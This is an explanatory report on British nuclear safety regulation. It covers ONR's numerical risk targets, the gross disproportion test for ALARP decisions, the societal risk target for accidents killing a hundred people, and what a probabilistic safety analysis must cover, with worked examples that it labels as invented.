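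The example of the plant with two diesels shows how the analysts' model can affect the comparison. Suppose that a release from this plant would give the imaginary person more than 1,000 mSv, and that the containment fails in one accident in ten. The analyst who overlooked the shared battery put the frequency of fuel damage at about 1 in a million a year, which gives a release frequency of 1 in 10 million, well below the objective of 1 in a million. With the battery in both trees, the release frequency is about 2.6 in a million, which is above the objective but still well below the level of 1 in 10,000. Other faults would add to this total. ONR set the targets for a PSA that includes all faults, so inspectors have to adjust the targets if the analysis leaves some out.

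### What meeting a level means in law

Most of the targets have no legal force. The exceptions are two levels for normal operation that are also legal dose limits, 20 mSv a year for employees who work with radiation and 1 mSv a year for people off the site. No law makes it an offence to exceed the level in Targets 5 to 8. The legal duty is to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and it applies whether the risk is above the level, below the objective or in between.

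ONR accepts that a plant's risk may be unacceptable even when the dutyholder has done everything reasonably practicable, and that it may be broadly acceptable even when the dutyholder has not met this legal duty.

An old plant may exceed a level because its designers worked to earlier standards. Inspectors then assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable and press the dutyholder to look for them, with new research if necessary. The plant should keep operating only if the dutyholder can show that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it later. ONR also considers whether to shut the plant down.

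Inspectors stop asking for improvements once risk falls below the objective, but the dutyholder's duty to reduce risk continues. If a plant meets every objective and its owner discovers that a £20,000 alarm would avert an expected loss of £50,000, inspectors need not ask for the alarm, but the law requires the owner to install it. An owner may lawfully stop making improvements while risk is still above the objective if every remaining measure would be grossly disproportionate.

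ONR's advice to designers is less clear. It says in the SAPs that operators should not in general use the objectives as design targets or as evidence that a risk is ALARP, but in TAG-005 that new facilities should aim to achieve them where reasonably practicable. A designer can follow both by aiming for the objective and continuing to look for improvements after reaching it. But a company under pressure to control costs has an obvious reason to stop at the objective, especially as it knows that inspectors will have stopped asking for improvements. In the 2026 draft, ONR renames the objective the regulatory focus level.

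### A gross disproportion calculation

This example is illustrative, and its figures are invented. A change to a plant would cut the frequency of one serious accident from 2 to 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant will run for another 40 years, and the accident would cost £5 billion, including deaths, clean-up and economic damage. The change is therefore worth:

1 in 100,000 a year × 40 years × £5 billion = £2 million

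An ordinary cost-benefit test would support spending up to £2 million. Under the Edwards test, the analyst multiplies this by a disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 10, the dutyholder would have to spend up to £20 million. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives an equivalent rule, that a measure is not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than the factor.

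Neither Parliament nor the courts have fixed the factor. In TAG-005, ONR says that there is no definitive legal guidance and repeats the figures that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested at the Sizewell B inquiry. HSE says in its guidance that its nuclear inspectors took these figures as a starting point.

| Who is at risk | Locke's factor | Spending justified in the example |
|---|---|---|
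| The public, low risk | About 2 | £4 million |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £6 million |
| The public, high risk | About 10 | £20 million |

Suppose the equipment costs £12 million to buy and install. The work extends a planned shutdown, losing £3 million in electricity sales, but the new equipment saves the owner £1 million in replacement costs. ONR allows the owner to count the lost sales from the extension, but not those from the original shutdown. The owner should also subtract its own savings, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a guide from the division that regulated major hazards outside the nuclear industry. The net cost is £14 million, or seven times the benefit.

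The owner has to make the change if the factor is 10 but not if it is 2. If the accident would give someone off the site more than 1,000 mSv, its present frequency of 2 in 100,000 a year lies between the objective and the level in Target 8. The risk to the public is neither clearly low nor clearly high, so Locke's figures do not determine which factor applies. ONR expects the factor to rise with the risk, but it has not published a scale. An inspector and the owner could reasonably disagree over whether the factor should be 5 or 8, and the decision would depend on which they used.

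The other inputs are at least as uncertain. If the accident would cost £50 billion instead of £5 billion, a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending £200 million. If the plant has only four years left to run, the same factor would justify only £2 million. The example also doesn't discount future losses, as economists do. At an assumed rate of 3.5% a year, the benefit of the change falls from £2 million to about £1.1 million.

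For these reasons, ONR says that most ALARP decisions do not need cost-benefit analysis, and that it should never be the whole argument. Dutyholders cannot use it to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, and should not use it to reject relevant good practice unless their alternative is at least as good. In the example, if operators of similar plants already have the equipment, the owner will probably have to install it, whatever disproportion factor the owner proposes.

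### Is the test too lax, too costly or too vague?

The test can seem too lax because a dutyholder may leave people exposed to a known risk on grounds of cost. The dutyholder also makes the first estimate of that cost and knows its own finances better than any inspector. Owners of older plants gain most from this, because the benefit of an improvement falls each year and an owner could postpone a change until it is no longer worth making.

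ONR inspectors disregard whether the owner can afford the measure, and they take relevant good practice as the normal minimum. They may accept an argument from short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk stays below the BSLs. These rules prevent the worst abuses, but most of them are ONR policy, so a dutyholder could challenge them, and a court would then decide what was reasonably practicable.

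An economist may instead object that gross disproportion requires too much spending. With a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £10 million to avert an expected loss of £1 million, when the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Cautious assumptions make this worse. If analysts overestimate the accident frequency fivefold and then apply a factor of 10, the company spends up to fifty times the realistic benefit. *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a report by the economic consultants NERA, recommended that ONR learn more about the costs its decisions impose and use economic advice on some issues, and ONR accepted these recommendations.

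In HSE's 1992 account, employers may consider cost, and the regulator should not press them beyond a certain point, but they must err on the side of safety. HSE also noted that people dislike risks that others impose on them, and that society is particularly averse to accidents that kill many people at once. These are good reasons for some bias towards safety, but they do not show that it should be tenfold. It may also be double counting to include an allowance for public aversion in the cost of the accident and then multiply by a high factor for the same reason.

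The complaint that the test is too vague has the most support in the regulators' own documents. HSE tells inspectors that the disproportion must always be gross, but does not define "gross" or have a formula for it. NERA asked ONR to refine its guidance on gross disproportion, and ONR agreed, but the current edition of TAG-005 still gives only Locke's figures.

ONR replies that the test is mainly a matter of reasoned argument, and that dutyholders can usually find the answer in relevant good practice without calculating anything. HSE likewise suggests looking at what others did in comparable cases. This works well for a familiar pump or valve but less well for a new type of reactor, and ONR concedes that good practice is usually only a starting point in novel situations. The dutyholder then has to argue from first principles, using a PSA that may draw on little operating experience and a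 disproportion factor with no fixed value.

HSE is now reviewing the ALARP guidelines it issued to its inspectors in 2001. HSE (2025) says it is also preparing to publish the tolerability framework as web pages, and that it does not intend to change the principles.

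## Societal risk: limits for accidents that could kill a hundred people

An accident can add very little to any one person's risk and still kill a great many people. Suppose that a release gives one million people 2 millisieverts (mSv) each, roughly what the average person in Britain receives from natural sources in a year. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each person's chance of dying from cancer rises by 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of deaths is:

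1,000,000 people × 0.002 sieverts × 5% per sievert = 100 deaths

If this happened once in 1,000 years, the risk to each person would be 1 in 10 million a year, a tenth of the Target 7 objective for individuals off the site. In a real release, people near the site would receive more than 2 mSv and people further away less. A limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people share it. Regulators call the risk of accidents that harm many people at once societal risk, and ONR has a separate target for it, Target 9.

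### Frequency–number curves

Analysts usually show societal risk on a frequency–number (F–N) curve. For each number of deaths, N, they add up the frequencies of all the accidents that would kill at least N people, and plot the total, F, against N. Both scales are logarithmic. This example uses invented numbers:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of at least N deaths (F) |
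|---|---|---|---|
| Small release | 10 | 100 in a million a year | 106 in a million a year |
| Medium release | 100 | 5 in a million a year | 6 in a million a year |
| Large release | 1,000 | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year |

F is a total, so designers cannot lower the curve by describing one accident as ten rarer ones, as they could with the separate points they compared with Farmer's line. A regulator can set a limit as a line across the whole graph or as a single point on it. Target 9 is a single point, at 100 deaths.

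### From Canvey Island to Target 9

HSE's 1978 study of the plants around Canvey Island estimated how often accidents there might cause more than various numbers of casualties. HSE later used Canvey as evidence of what society would tolerate. In R2P2, its 2001 framework, HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if its frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year.

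The nuclear figure came from the Hinkley Point inquiry. Barnes concluded in 1990 that an event causing between one hundred and several hundred deaths, immediate or eventual, should not happen more than once in 100,000 years. HSE adopted this figure in its paper on tolerability, allowing for the effect of the weather on the number of deaths.

Inspectors first applied the societal risk limit indirectly. In the 1992 SAPs, HSE limited the frequency of releases above stated quantities of two radioactive substances. It chose the quantities by predicting how many cancer deaths they would cause. According to ONR, the relationship between the size of a release and the number of deaths was uncertain, and inspectors had to work out equivalent quantities for sites that held mainly other substances. The regulator commissioned research on both problems, but it did not produce a satisfactory result.

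In the 2006 edition, ONR's predecessor replaced the release limit with Target 9, which limits the number of deaths directly. It had also considered measuring an accident by how far the emergency planning area around the site would have to grow, but found too little technical support. The Health Protection Agency, then the government's adviser on radiation, studied how the possible measures would work at particular British sites.

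Target 9 covers the total risk, from all accidents at a site, of 100 or more deaths among workers and the public. The BSL is 1 in 100,000 a year and the BSO is 1 in 10 million. The 2014 edition has the same figures. Because the target applies to the whole site, four identical reactors on one site would each have to stay below 1 in 40 million a year to meet the BSO. There is no limit for the country as a whole, so ten sites exactly at the BSL would have a combined frequency of such accidents of 1 in 10,000 a year.

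The nuclear level looks stricter than the one in R2P2. If the permitted frequency halves when the number of deaths doubles, R2P2's figure for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths, which is ten times the BSL in Target 9. The deaths also differ, because an explosion at a chemical plant kills most of its victims at once, while ONR expects most of the deaths in Target 9 to be from cancer, many of them years later.

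### How analysts reach a number of deaths

A Level 3 PSA takes the frequency and source term of each release category from Level 2 and models how the wind carries the material. According to ONR's guide for inspectors who check these calculations, *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), the most widely used model in Britain is R-91, which dates from 1979. It assumes that the plume spreads in a bell-shaped pattern and that the weather along its whole path is the same as at the site. These assumptions are reasonable from about 100 metres to a few tens of kilometres. Analysts need another model for longer distances, where many of the exposed people may live.

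Next, they estimate the dose people would receive from the passing plume, the air they breathe, material on the ground and contaminated food, allowing for protective actions such as sheltering and food bans. They add up everyone's doses to get the collective dose, which is 2,000 person-sieverts in the example of a million people. They then multiply this by the risk of fatal cancer per sievert to estimate the number of fatal cancers. They calculate early deaths from radiation sickness separately, because it affects only people who receive high doses in a short time.

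The analysts repeat the calculation for many samples of the weather at the site. A release that would kill 20 people if the wind blew out to sea might kill 400 if rain washed the plume down over a city. To compare the results with Target 9, they can add up:

frequency of 100 or more deaths = Σ (release frequency × share of weather conditions in which the release kills 100 or more)

Suppose a release has a frequency of 2 in a million a year and would kill at least 100 people in 30% of weather conditions. It contributes 0.6 in a million a year to the total. ONR also mentions a simpler method, which counts the whole frequency if at least half of the weather conditions lead to more than 100 deaths, and none of it otherwise. Under that method, this release would contribute nothing.

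ONR illustrates the weakness of both methods with two accidents that would most often cause about 60 and 70 deaths. The simpler method excludes both. The fuller method includes them only in the unusual weather that would push them past 100 deaths. The resulting frequencies differ more than tenfold, although one accident is only slightly worse than the other. For accidents that typically cause 600 and 700 deaths, the two frequencies are almost the same.

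The source term is usually the largest uncertainty. For iodine released after a large pipe break in a pressurised water reactor, ONR suggests the true figure could be 5 to 50 times higher or lower than the best estimate. It suggests a factor of 10 for the dispersion model and 3 for converting dose into risk of death. For plutonium released by a fire at a reprocessing plant, the source term could be wrong by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. The number of cancer deaths rises roughly in proportion to the source term, so even a factor of 5 means an estimate of 100 deaths could be anywhere from 20 to 500. ONR says the figures are illustrative and that it gives them because people sometimes underestimate these uncertainties.

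### What the count includes

Even if analysts knew the size of the release exactly, the number of deaths would depend on which doses they counted. These changes to the example are again invented, and each applies separately:

| Assumption | Deaths counted |
|---|---|
| One million people receive 2 mSv each, at 5% per sievert | 100 |
| The risk is 5.5% per sievert, the figure ONR now recommends for the whole population | 110 |
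| Another 50 million people in Britain receive 0.02 mSv each, and the analysts include them | 150 |
| 300,000 of the million live abroad, and the analysts leave them out | 70 |
| Sheltering and food bans halve the average dose | 50 |

Since the threshold is 100 deaths, any of these choices could decide whether the release counts towards Target 9.

ONR settles some of them in the current SAPs, where it asks analysts to count only deaths in the UK population, and only those from doses received within 100 years. The time limit matters little for caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years and gives off about nine-tenths of its radiation in the first century. It could matter far more for plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, although plutonium becomes harder for people to take in as it sinks into the soil. Counting only UK deaths makes the calculation more manageable but is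 difficult to defend on grounds of harm, since a death in France is as serious as one in Kent. It leaves out deaths abroad from a plume that crosses the border, as the one from Windscale did in 1957.

ONR expects most of the deaths to come from "very low doses to very large populations", but also says that analysts should avoid calculating cancer deaths from "trivial" doses. It gives no figure in its text on Target 9 to separate very low doses from trivial ones, and refers inspectors to advice from the UK Health Security Agency and the International Commission on Radiological Protection. ONR notes that advice on this distinction, and on the 100-year limit, is still evolving.

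When analysts compare doses with Targets 7 and 8, the targets for individuals, they may allow only for long-term protective actions, such as food bans and decontamination. For Target 9, they may also allow for short-term actions, such as evacuation, if the dutyholder can justify assuming that these would happen.

ONR has a more direct control, a limit on how many people live close to a new reactor. According to *Too Close To Home* (2026), an article on planning rules by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, developers count the population in one-kilometre rings out to 30 kilometres and give more weight to people nearer the site. A site fails if the weighted figures exceed the equivalent of 1,000 people per square kilometre all round, or 5,000 in any 30-degree slice. The test keeps reactors away from cities, where an accident could cause many high doses, but it does not limit small doses to people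 beyond 30 kilometres.

### Do statistical deaths count?

The hundred deaths in the example are statistical. In a population of one million, about a quarter of a million people would probably die of cancer anyway, so nobody could identify the extra hundred or show that they existed. The estimate of risk per sievert comes from studies of people who received much higher doses or dose rates, such as survivors of the atomic bombs. ONR accepts that it is uncertain whether the same risk applies to the low doses that most people would receive in an accident. If a dose of 2 mSv does no harm, the release would kill nobody, and the owner could spend millions of pounds without preventing any deaths.

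But researchers could miss a hundred deaths among 250,000. If analysts ignored all low doses, a release that exposed a million people might count the same as no release. ONR responds that there is enough international agreement on methods, data and assumptions for dutyholders to use the target properly.

This seems reasonable if Target 9 is used to compare designs, because every designer makes the same assumptions about low doses and the errors largely cancel out. The argument is weaker if the target is used to predict the number of deaths. ONR's guidance leans towards comparison, since it lets inspectors treat the target as a measure of how well a design limits the likelihood of large releases.

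### Aversion to large accidents

At the BSL, accidents that each killed 100 people would cause one death every 1,000 years on average. In an industry where 1,000 workers all faced R2P2's upper limit for workers, an average of one would die every year. Regulators therefore tolerate many more deaths when they happen one at a time. The economist's objection to gross disproportion applies here too, since a life is worth the same however many people die at once, and money spent on preventing large accidents might save more people if it were spent on ordinary hazards.

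A large accident does harm that the number of deaths does not measure, such as fear, lost homes and the closure of other plants. ONR describes the target as a surrogate for such effects, including environmental damage and clean-up costs. On that view, the low frequency accounts for the other harms of an accident of that size, and does not imply that a death in a disaster is worse than any other.

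Target 9 can also seem too lenient towards the largest accidents, because it treats an accident that would kill 10,000 people the same as one that would kill 100. With a limit line of slope −1 through the BSL, an accident that killed 10,000 people would have to be a hundred times rarer than one that killed 100, at 1 in 10 million a year. ONR leaves its inspectors to take the number of deaths into account, and tells them that an accident with 1,000 deaths is less acceptable than one with 100 at the same frequency. A line would be more consistent, but designers would then need to estimate the frequency of extremely rare accidents, where estimates are least reliable.

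### Contaminated land and evacuation

The number of deaths is an imperfect measure of contamination. The same release could make similar areas of land unusable at a remote site and near a city, but it would kill fewer people at the remote site. The 1992 limit on releases avoided this problem because it applied to the amount of material that escaped. The rejected measure based on emergency planning areas might have better reflected the disruption people would suffer.

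Evacuation reduces radiation doses, and so the number of deaths that count towards Target 9, but it can itself kill people, especially those who are old or ill. Japanese authorities attributed more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement after the 2011 disaster, although some of these people had fled the tsunami, not the radiation. Because deaths caused by evacuation don't count towards Target 9, an analyst who assumes a wider evacuation will get a better result, even if the evacuation would do more harm than the radiation.

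ONR revised the SAPs in 2014 because of Fukushima, but did not change Target 9's figures. Its reply to both objections is that the target is only part of the case. Dutyholders' ALARP arguments must also include all the relevant effects on society that an accident would directly cause. The decision therefore takes account of evacuation and effects on land, but inspectors have no figure to compare them with.

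In the 2014 edition, the target covers deaths "from accidents at the site resulting in exposure to ionising radiation", which could include people who died in an evacuation. ONR's 2026 draft refers to deaths "due to exposure to ionising radiation", which seems to exclude them.

### How inspectors use the target

ONR presents Target 9 as a guide to whether an accident needs more detailed analysis. Inspectors use it particularly when someone off the site could receive more than about 1,000 mSv, because such an accident would probably affect many people. The dutyholder identifies the source terms that could kill 100 people and calculates their total frequency, using best estimates, site weather data and current population figures. It should also test how much expected population changes would alter the result.

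Inspectors should not treat 100 deaths as a sharp boundary. ONR tells them to make sure the analysis does not overlook an accident that would kill 99 people, and suggests looking at the total number of deaths as well as the frequency of accidents that pass the threshold. They should find out where and when the deaths would occur, and whether the computer models are suitable for those distances. Contaminated food may be the main source of long-term exposure, so they should also examine what the analysts assumed about who would eat it.

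The guidance with the 2006 edition also says that dutyholders should consider accidents below the hundred-death threshold in the ALARP argument if their frequency is above the objective. This would include an accident that would kill 40 people once in a million years. If many of the deaths would be immediate, the regulator's assumption that cancers would make up much of the total no longer holds, and inspectors should reconsider what the comparison means.

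In the 2026 draft, Target 9 becomes Risk Indicator 9, with the same two figures. The section on the risk framework does not repeat the 100-year and UK-only rules, and if ONR left them out altogether, dutyholders could count different numbers of deaths for the same release. The figures may also change. In March 2026, the government said in a ministerial statement that it would convene an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability of risk (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026). In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it intends to update the risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

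## Since 2006: what the analysis must cover and in what detail

A dutyholder could meet almost any numerical target by leaving things out of the model. If the analysts ignore fires, the calculated risk from fire is zero. Inspectors therefore have to judge what a PSA covers, and in how much detail, before they compare its results with the targets. In the current Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), ONR gives them three principles for this:

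- FA.10: the dutyholder should carry out "suitable and sufficient PSA" as part of its fault analysis and of developing the design.
- FA.12: the PSA should extend to every significant source of radioactivity, every operating state that the plant is allowed to be in, and "all relevant initiating faults".
- FA.13: the model should be "an adequate representation of the facility and/or site".

Two neighbouring principles, FA.11 and FA.14, concern keeping the PSA current and making use of it.

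Inspectors have a lot of discretion in applying words such as "sufficient", "relevant" and "adequate". In TAG-116, the guide for non-specialists, ONR explains that a suitable and sufficient PSA is broad enough to capture the risk from the facility and detailed enough to help show that the risk is ALARP. Most of the detail is in TAG-030, the guide for PSA specialists, now in its eighth issue.

### What changed after Fukushima

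The three principles have had these numbers since the 2006 edition, and FA.10 has not changed. ONR expanded the rest of the PSA text in 2014. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Britain's Chief Nuclear Inspector reported that year that the 2006 SAPs had no significant gaps, but recommended a review to make sure they reflected the lessons of the accident. When revising the text, ONR also took account of a newer IAEA standard on reactor design.

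The 2014 edition has several expectations that are missing from the PSA section of the 2006 edition by ONR's predecessor:

- FA.12 now mentions operating states. The 2006 edition listed shutdown only in its general advice on finding faults.
- Where an accident could have significant consequences off the site, the PSA should go at least as far as Level 2. It should include external events worse than those in the design basis if they could realistically cause a significant release.
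- Analysts should consider combinations of hazards, faults that affect several facilities at once, and faults that spread from one facility to another.
- They should follow each fault sequence until the plant is stable and safe, and model any repairs this depends on.

In 2006, the natural hazard frequencies used in a PSA also had to meet the engineering principles on hazards. Since 2014, analysts have used a justified best estimate of these frequencies.

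Most of these additions closely match what happened in Japan, where a flood beyond the design basis disabled several reactors and left them without power for days. The finding of no significant gaps is still defensible, because "all relevant initiating faults" always included such a flood. But before these additions, an analyst could have modelled a single reactor for only 24 hours without contradicting anything in the PSA section.

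### Which facilities need a PSA

Every power reactor needs a PSA, because it is often the only technique that can reveal complicated dependencies between faults, equipment, operators and support systems. For other complex plants, such as a reprocessing works, ONR suggests that inspectors ask whether design basis analysis (DBA) captures those dependencies. If they doubt it, they should ask to see a PSA or a simpler quantitative risk analysis. A facility that might challenge Targets 5 to 9 also needs a PSA. A facility with little radioactive material, or one that stores it passively with no pumps or power supplies to fail, is unlikely to come near the targets. Its owner may still choose to produce a PSA, but inspectors should not concentrate on whether it has one.

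For an old waste store with unknown contents, a PSA may be meaningless, because what could start an accident, how it would develop and how much material would escape all depend on what is in the store. Suppose analysts can only say that a fire would happen between once in 100 years and once in 100,000 years, and that the amount released could vary by a factor of 100. The product of frequency and release then varies by a factor of 100,000. The result could be far above or far below a target, so a single figure from the middle of the range would be misleading.

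ONR suggests that the owner of such a store might produce a bounding analysis, which uses assumptions severe enough to cover whatever the store contains. This can show which unknowns matter most, so the owner can investigate them. Even a fault tree with no numbers can help, for example by showing that the fire alarm and the ventilation depend on the same power supply. In the introduction to the SAPs, ONR also says that it may concentrate on the hazard (the potential for harm) rather than the risk (the chance of harm) where the hazard is particularly high or knowledge of the risk is very uncertain. At an old store, inspectors could therefore press the owner to move the waste somewhere safer without waiting for a credible risk figure.

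An owner without a full PSA can also use a single probabilistic argument. If a ventilation system does not fully meet a deterministic requirement, a realistic estimate of its reliability may help to show that the risk is ALARP. The owner still has to provide adequate DBA.

### Every source, every operating state

ONR expects analysts to identify the quantity, form and location of all the radioactive material in the facility, and to justify leaving any of it out. At a power station, this includes the reactor core, which usually carries the highest risk, as well as used fuel kept in ponds or moved by crane and waste stored in tanks. Analysts can model the smaller sources in less detail.

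A reactor can also release radioactive material without core damage. In a pressurised water reactor, thin tubes in the steam generators separate the water that cools the core from the water that boils to drive the turbine. If a tube breaks, some of the radioactive coolant can escape even though the fuel is intact. The doses would be small, but these accidents happen more often than core damage and count towards the lower dose bands of Target 8. A PSA limited to core damage would leave them out, so ONR expects dutyholders to study them, preferably in a separate part of the analysis.

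The operating states run from full power through low power, shutdown and refuelling to start-up. Analysts typically model full power first. A reactor that has shut down produces much less heat, but its operators may have opened the containment and taken safety equipment apart for maintenance. They also do more of the work by hand, which affects how analysts treat human error. At full power, analysts can argue that plant records of unplanned shutdowns already include those caused by operators. For low power and shutdown, ONR generally expects analysts to analyse explicitly the mistakes that could start an accident.

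### Every fault, down to once in a billion years

Initiating faults include equipment failures, human errors, internal hazards such as fires and dropped loads, and external hazards, both natural and man-made. ONR expects analysts to search for them systematically and record the search. They can work downwards from a release to everything that might cause it, or upwards from the failure of each component to its effects. They should also look at what has gone wrong at similar plants. The search should cover partial failures as well as total ones, since operators may find it harder to recognise a pump that delivers half its flow than one that stops.

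Hazards can also occur together. The same storm can bring the highest wind and the highest sea, an earthquake can start a fire, and a long flood may coincide with an unrelated event. Analysts who treat each hazard alone may assume that equipment will be available when another hazard has disabled it.

ONR tells inspectors to check that the PSA does not use a frequency cut-off taken from DBA, such as once in 100,000 years. The PSA should include initiating faults as rare as once in a billion years if the consequences could be high. Faults this rare can matter because there may be many of them. If a hundred of them each led directly to an accident that killed 100 people, their combined frequency would be 1 in 10 million a year, equal to the Target 9 objective.

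No plant's records can support a frequency estimate of once in a billion years. For very large earthquakes, analysts have to extrapolate from smaller ones, and their estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Such estimates are still useful for deciding whether a fault deserves attention, provided nobody treats them as measurements.

### Screening

Analysts cannot model every conceivable hazard in full, so they start with a complete list, remove the hazards that cannot matter at the site, and model the rest. At an inland station they would remove coastal flooding, and elsewhere they might remove a hazard because it is too rare, or too weak to damage anything important. These decisions largely determine what the PSA costs to produce. ONR expects analysts to state and justify their criteria, and to give reasons for every hazard they remove or keep. Under the SAPs, rare faults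 need to be in the model only if they might reasonably affect how the facility is designed or operated.

Faults that are negligible individually may not be negligible together. Suppose that analysts remove thirty hazards because each would damage the fuel less than once in 10 million years. Together, these hazards could damage the fuel up to 30 times in 10 million years, about four times the 7 calculated for loss of the grid at the illustrative plant with two diesel generators. ONR asks inspectors to consider whether the dutyholder has judged, where possible, how large the excluded risks are compared with the calculated ones.

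The computer program also discards some of the risk. A large model produces far too many combinations of failures to list, so analysts set the program to leave out any below a chosen frequency. They are supposed to lower this cut-off until the total risk stops changing noticeably.

### How a gap skews the results

An incomplete PSA gives a total that is too low, and inspectors can allow for this when they compare it with a target. It also distorts the owner's view of what matters most, which is harder to correct. ONR warns that the insights from an incomplete PSA will be skewed towards whatever the analysts have modelled. At the illustrative plant, for example, pipe breaks might damage the fuel 30 times in 10 million years and losses of the grid 7 times, while shutdown, which nobody has modelled, would add 60.

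| Cause of fuel damage | Frequency (in 10 million a year) | Share in a PSA without shutdown | Share in a complete PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe breaks at power | 30 | 81% | 31% |
| Loss of the grid at power | 7 | 19% | 7% |
| Faults during shutdown | 60 | – | 62% |

With the incomplete PSA, the owner would spend money on the pipes and might also make the plant less safe. If it used the PSA to plan maintenance, work on a diesel generator would appear to add risk at power but none during shutdown, because the model contains no shutdown faults. The owner would then move the work to shutdown, when most of the risk arises.

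Uneven conservatism can also skew the comparison. ONR gives the example of an earthquake analysis that is more conservative than the analysis of internal faults. When a dutyholder uses a PSA to support a design change, the model has to cover the parts of the plant that the change affects. If there is no time to extend the model, the analysts should assess the missing parts with a simpler calculation or a qualitative argument.

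### Several reactors on one site

Analysts have traditionally modelled one reactor at a time, although most nuclear sites have several facilities. According to ONR, PSA work at every multi-reactor site in the UK has so far concentrated on one representative reactor. The PSAs for the advanced gas-cooled reactors do include faults that affect more than one reactor, such as loss of the grid, and model the shared supplies of feedwater accordingly. For Hinkley Point C, the two-reactor station under construction in Somerset, the dutyholder added a separate, simpler study of the risk from the whole site.

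The choice of model can matter a great deal for Target 9, which counts accidents that kill 100 or more people. Suppose an earthquake with a frequency of 2 in a million a year would damage two neighbouring reactors, and the release from each would eventually kill 60 people. A PSA of either reactor would show an accident with 60 deaths, which does not count towards the target. Adding the two PSAs together would give 60 deaths at 4 in a million a year, which still does not count. In reality, the earthquake would cause one accident with 120 deaths, and its frequency of 2 in a million a year is twenty times the Target 9 objective.

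Research for ONR supports adding the deaths in this way when the releases happen at the same time. Simple addition approximated both individual and societal risk well. The effects were more complicated when one release followed another.

Reactors on one site can also depend on each other in ways that a model of a single reactor leaves out. They may share a control system, or have identical pumps with the same defect. A release from one reactor may stop operators from reaching a valve at another. Target 8 applies to each facility separately, so an owner could make a site look better by dividing it into many small facilities. ONR tells inspectors to watch for this.

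Still, ONR does not require a single model of the whole site. Depending on how strongly the facilities interact, it accepts anything from an argument that one reactor represents the rest to a fully integrated model. It sees little value in a detailed multi-reactor PSA for a site that will soon close. It also notes that estimates already uncertain for one reactor, such as those for common cause failures and earthquake damage, become more uncertain for several. If the assumptions would dominate the results, the dutyholder may learn little from a large and expensive model. ONR's position is reasonable for two reactors that share almost nothing, but the earthquake example shows that even a rough calculation for the site can reveal an accident that the individual reactors' PSAs omit.

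### Following the accident to the end

FA.13 covers the detail in the model. Analysts must decide the mission time, which is how long the safety systems must keep working. According to the IAEA guidance that ONR cites, many analysts have used 24 or 48 hours. ONR expects the analysis to continue until the plant reaches a stable, safe state that it can maintain without starting any further systems. If a sequence has not reached this state by the end of the mission time, analysts should count it as core damage.

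If a running diesel generator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, its chance of failing is about 2.4% over 24 hours and about 7% over a three-day grid outage caused by a storm. The analysis may also need to cover a longer period for new reactors designed to delay core damage. If a tank can cool the reactor for three days without pumps, an analyst who stops after 24 hours will count the sequence as a success without considering how the tank will be refilled.

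### Shared supplies and equipment under repair

The battery that the illustrative plant needed for both its diesels and its backup cooling is a shared support system. ONR expects analysts to record what each component depends on, including power, control signals and room cooling. A pump may start normally and then fail two hours later because the fan in its room has no power. Some dependencies are less obvious, such as when a pipe becomes so hot that vapour blocks the flow. Analysts sometimes simplify a model by treating a group of parts as a single "super-component", but they then have to show that this has not left out any dependency.

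A component may also be unavailable because somebody is testing or repairing it. Suppose that each diesel is out of service for 1% of the time, or nearly four days a year, and that the operating rules forbid taking both out together. The chance that neither works, leaving aside common causes, is then:

(0.02 × 0.02) + (2 × 0.01 × 0.02) = 0.0008

This is double the figure without maintenance. The second term is the chance that one diesel is under repair and the other fails. ONR expects the model to represent every configuration the plant's procedures allow and to leave out those they forbid.

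### Common causes and human error

For common cause failures, the simplest method is the beta factor. The analysts assume that a fixed fraction of a component's failures, beta, comes from a cause that disables all the similar components at once. With a beta of 5%, the illustrative plant's figure follows directly:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

This method gives the same answer for two diesels or four. More detailed methods, such as the alpha factor and the multiple Greek letter method, have separate terms for the failure of two, three or more components together. ONR expects a method detailed enough for the amount of redundancy in the design. It also expects analysts to consider common causes of failure between systems as well as within them, and to take account of the plant's defences against them, such as putting the machines in separate rooms.

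Staff may contribute to an accident by leaving a valve shut months before anyone needs it, by causing the initiating fault, or by misreading the situation when they respond to it. Analysts study each task, including the time available, the training, the stress and the working conditions, before estimating how likely an error is. ONR expects them to use evidence from the plant, such as simulator exercises and interviews with staff. Analysts must also subtract the time operators spend on other jobs from the time available to act.

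Operator errors are often connected. If an operator has to carry out two actions and has a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each, the chance of failing at both is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are independent. But an operator who has misdiagnosed the accident will probably get the second action wrong as well. If the chance of that is one half, the combined probability is 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher.

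### Three checks from the appendix

Appendix 1 of TAG-030 is a long checklist for power reactor PSAs, with a column headed "Met?". ONR tells its inspectors that a PSA need not meet every point in full, though ONR may apply the list more strictly when outside contractors do the review.

Grouping faults should not hide weaknesses. To save work, analysts group similar initiating faults and assign each group the total frequency of its faults and the effects of the worst one. If they group a turbine trip expected once a year with a total loss of feedwater expected once in 100 years, the model will treat the loss of feedwater as happening about once a year, a hundred times too often. The owner would also be unable to tell which fault caused the risk.

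Calculations should support every route through an event tree that ends in success. If the analysts claim that one pump out of two is enough after a pipe break, they need a realistic calculation for that plant showing that the fuel stays cool enough. Inspectors may repeat a sample of these calculations.

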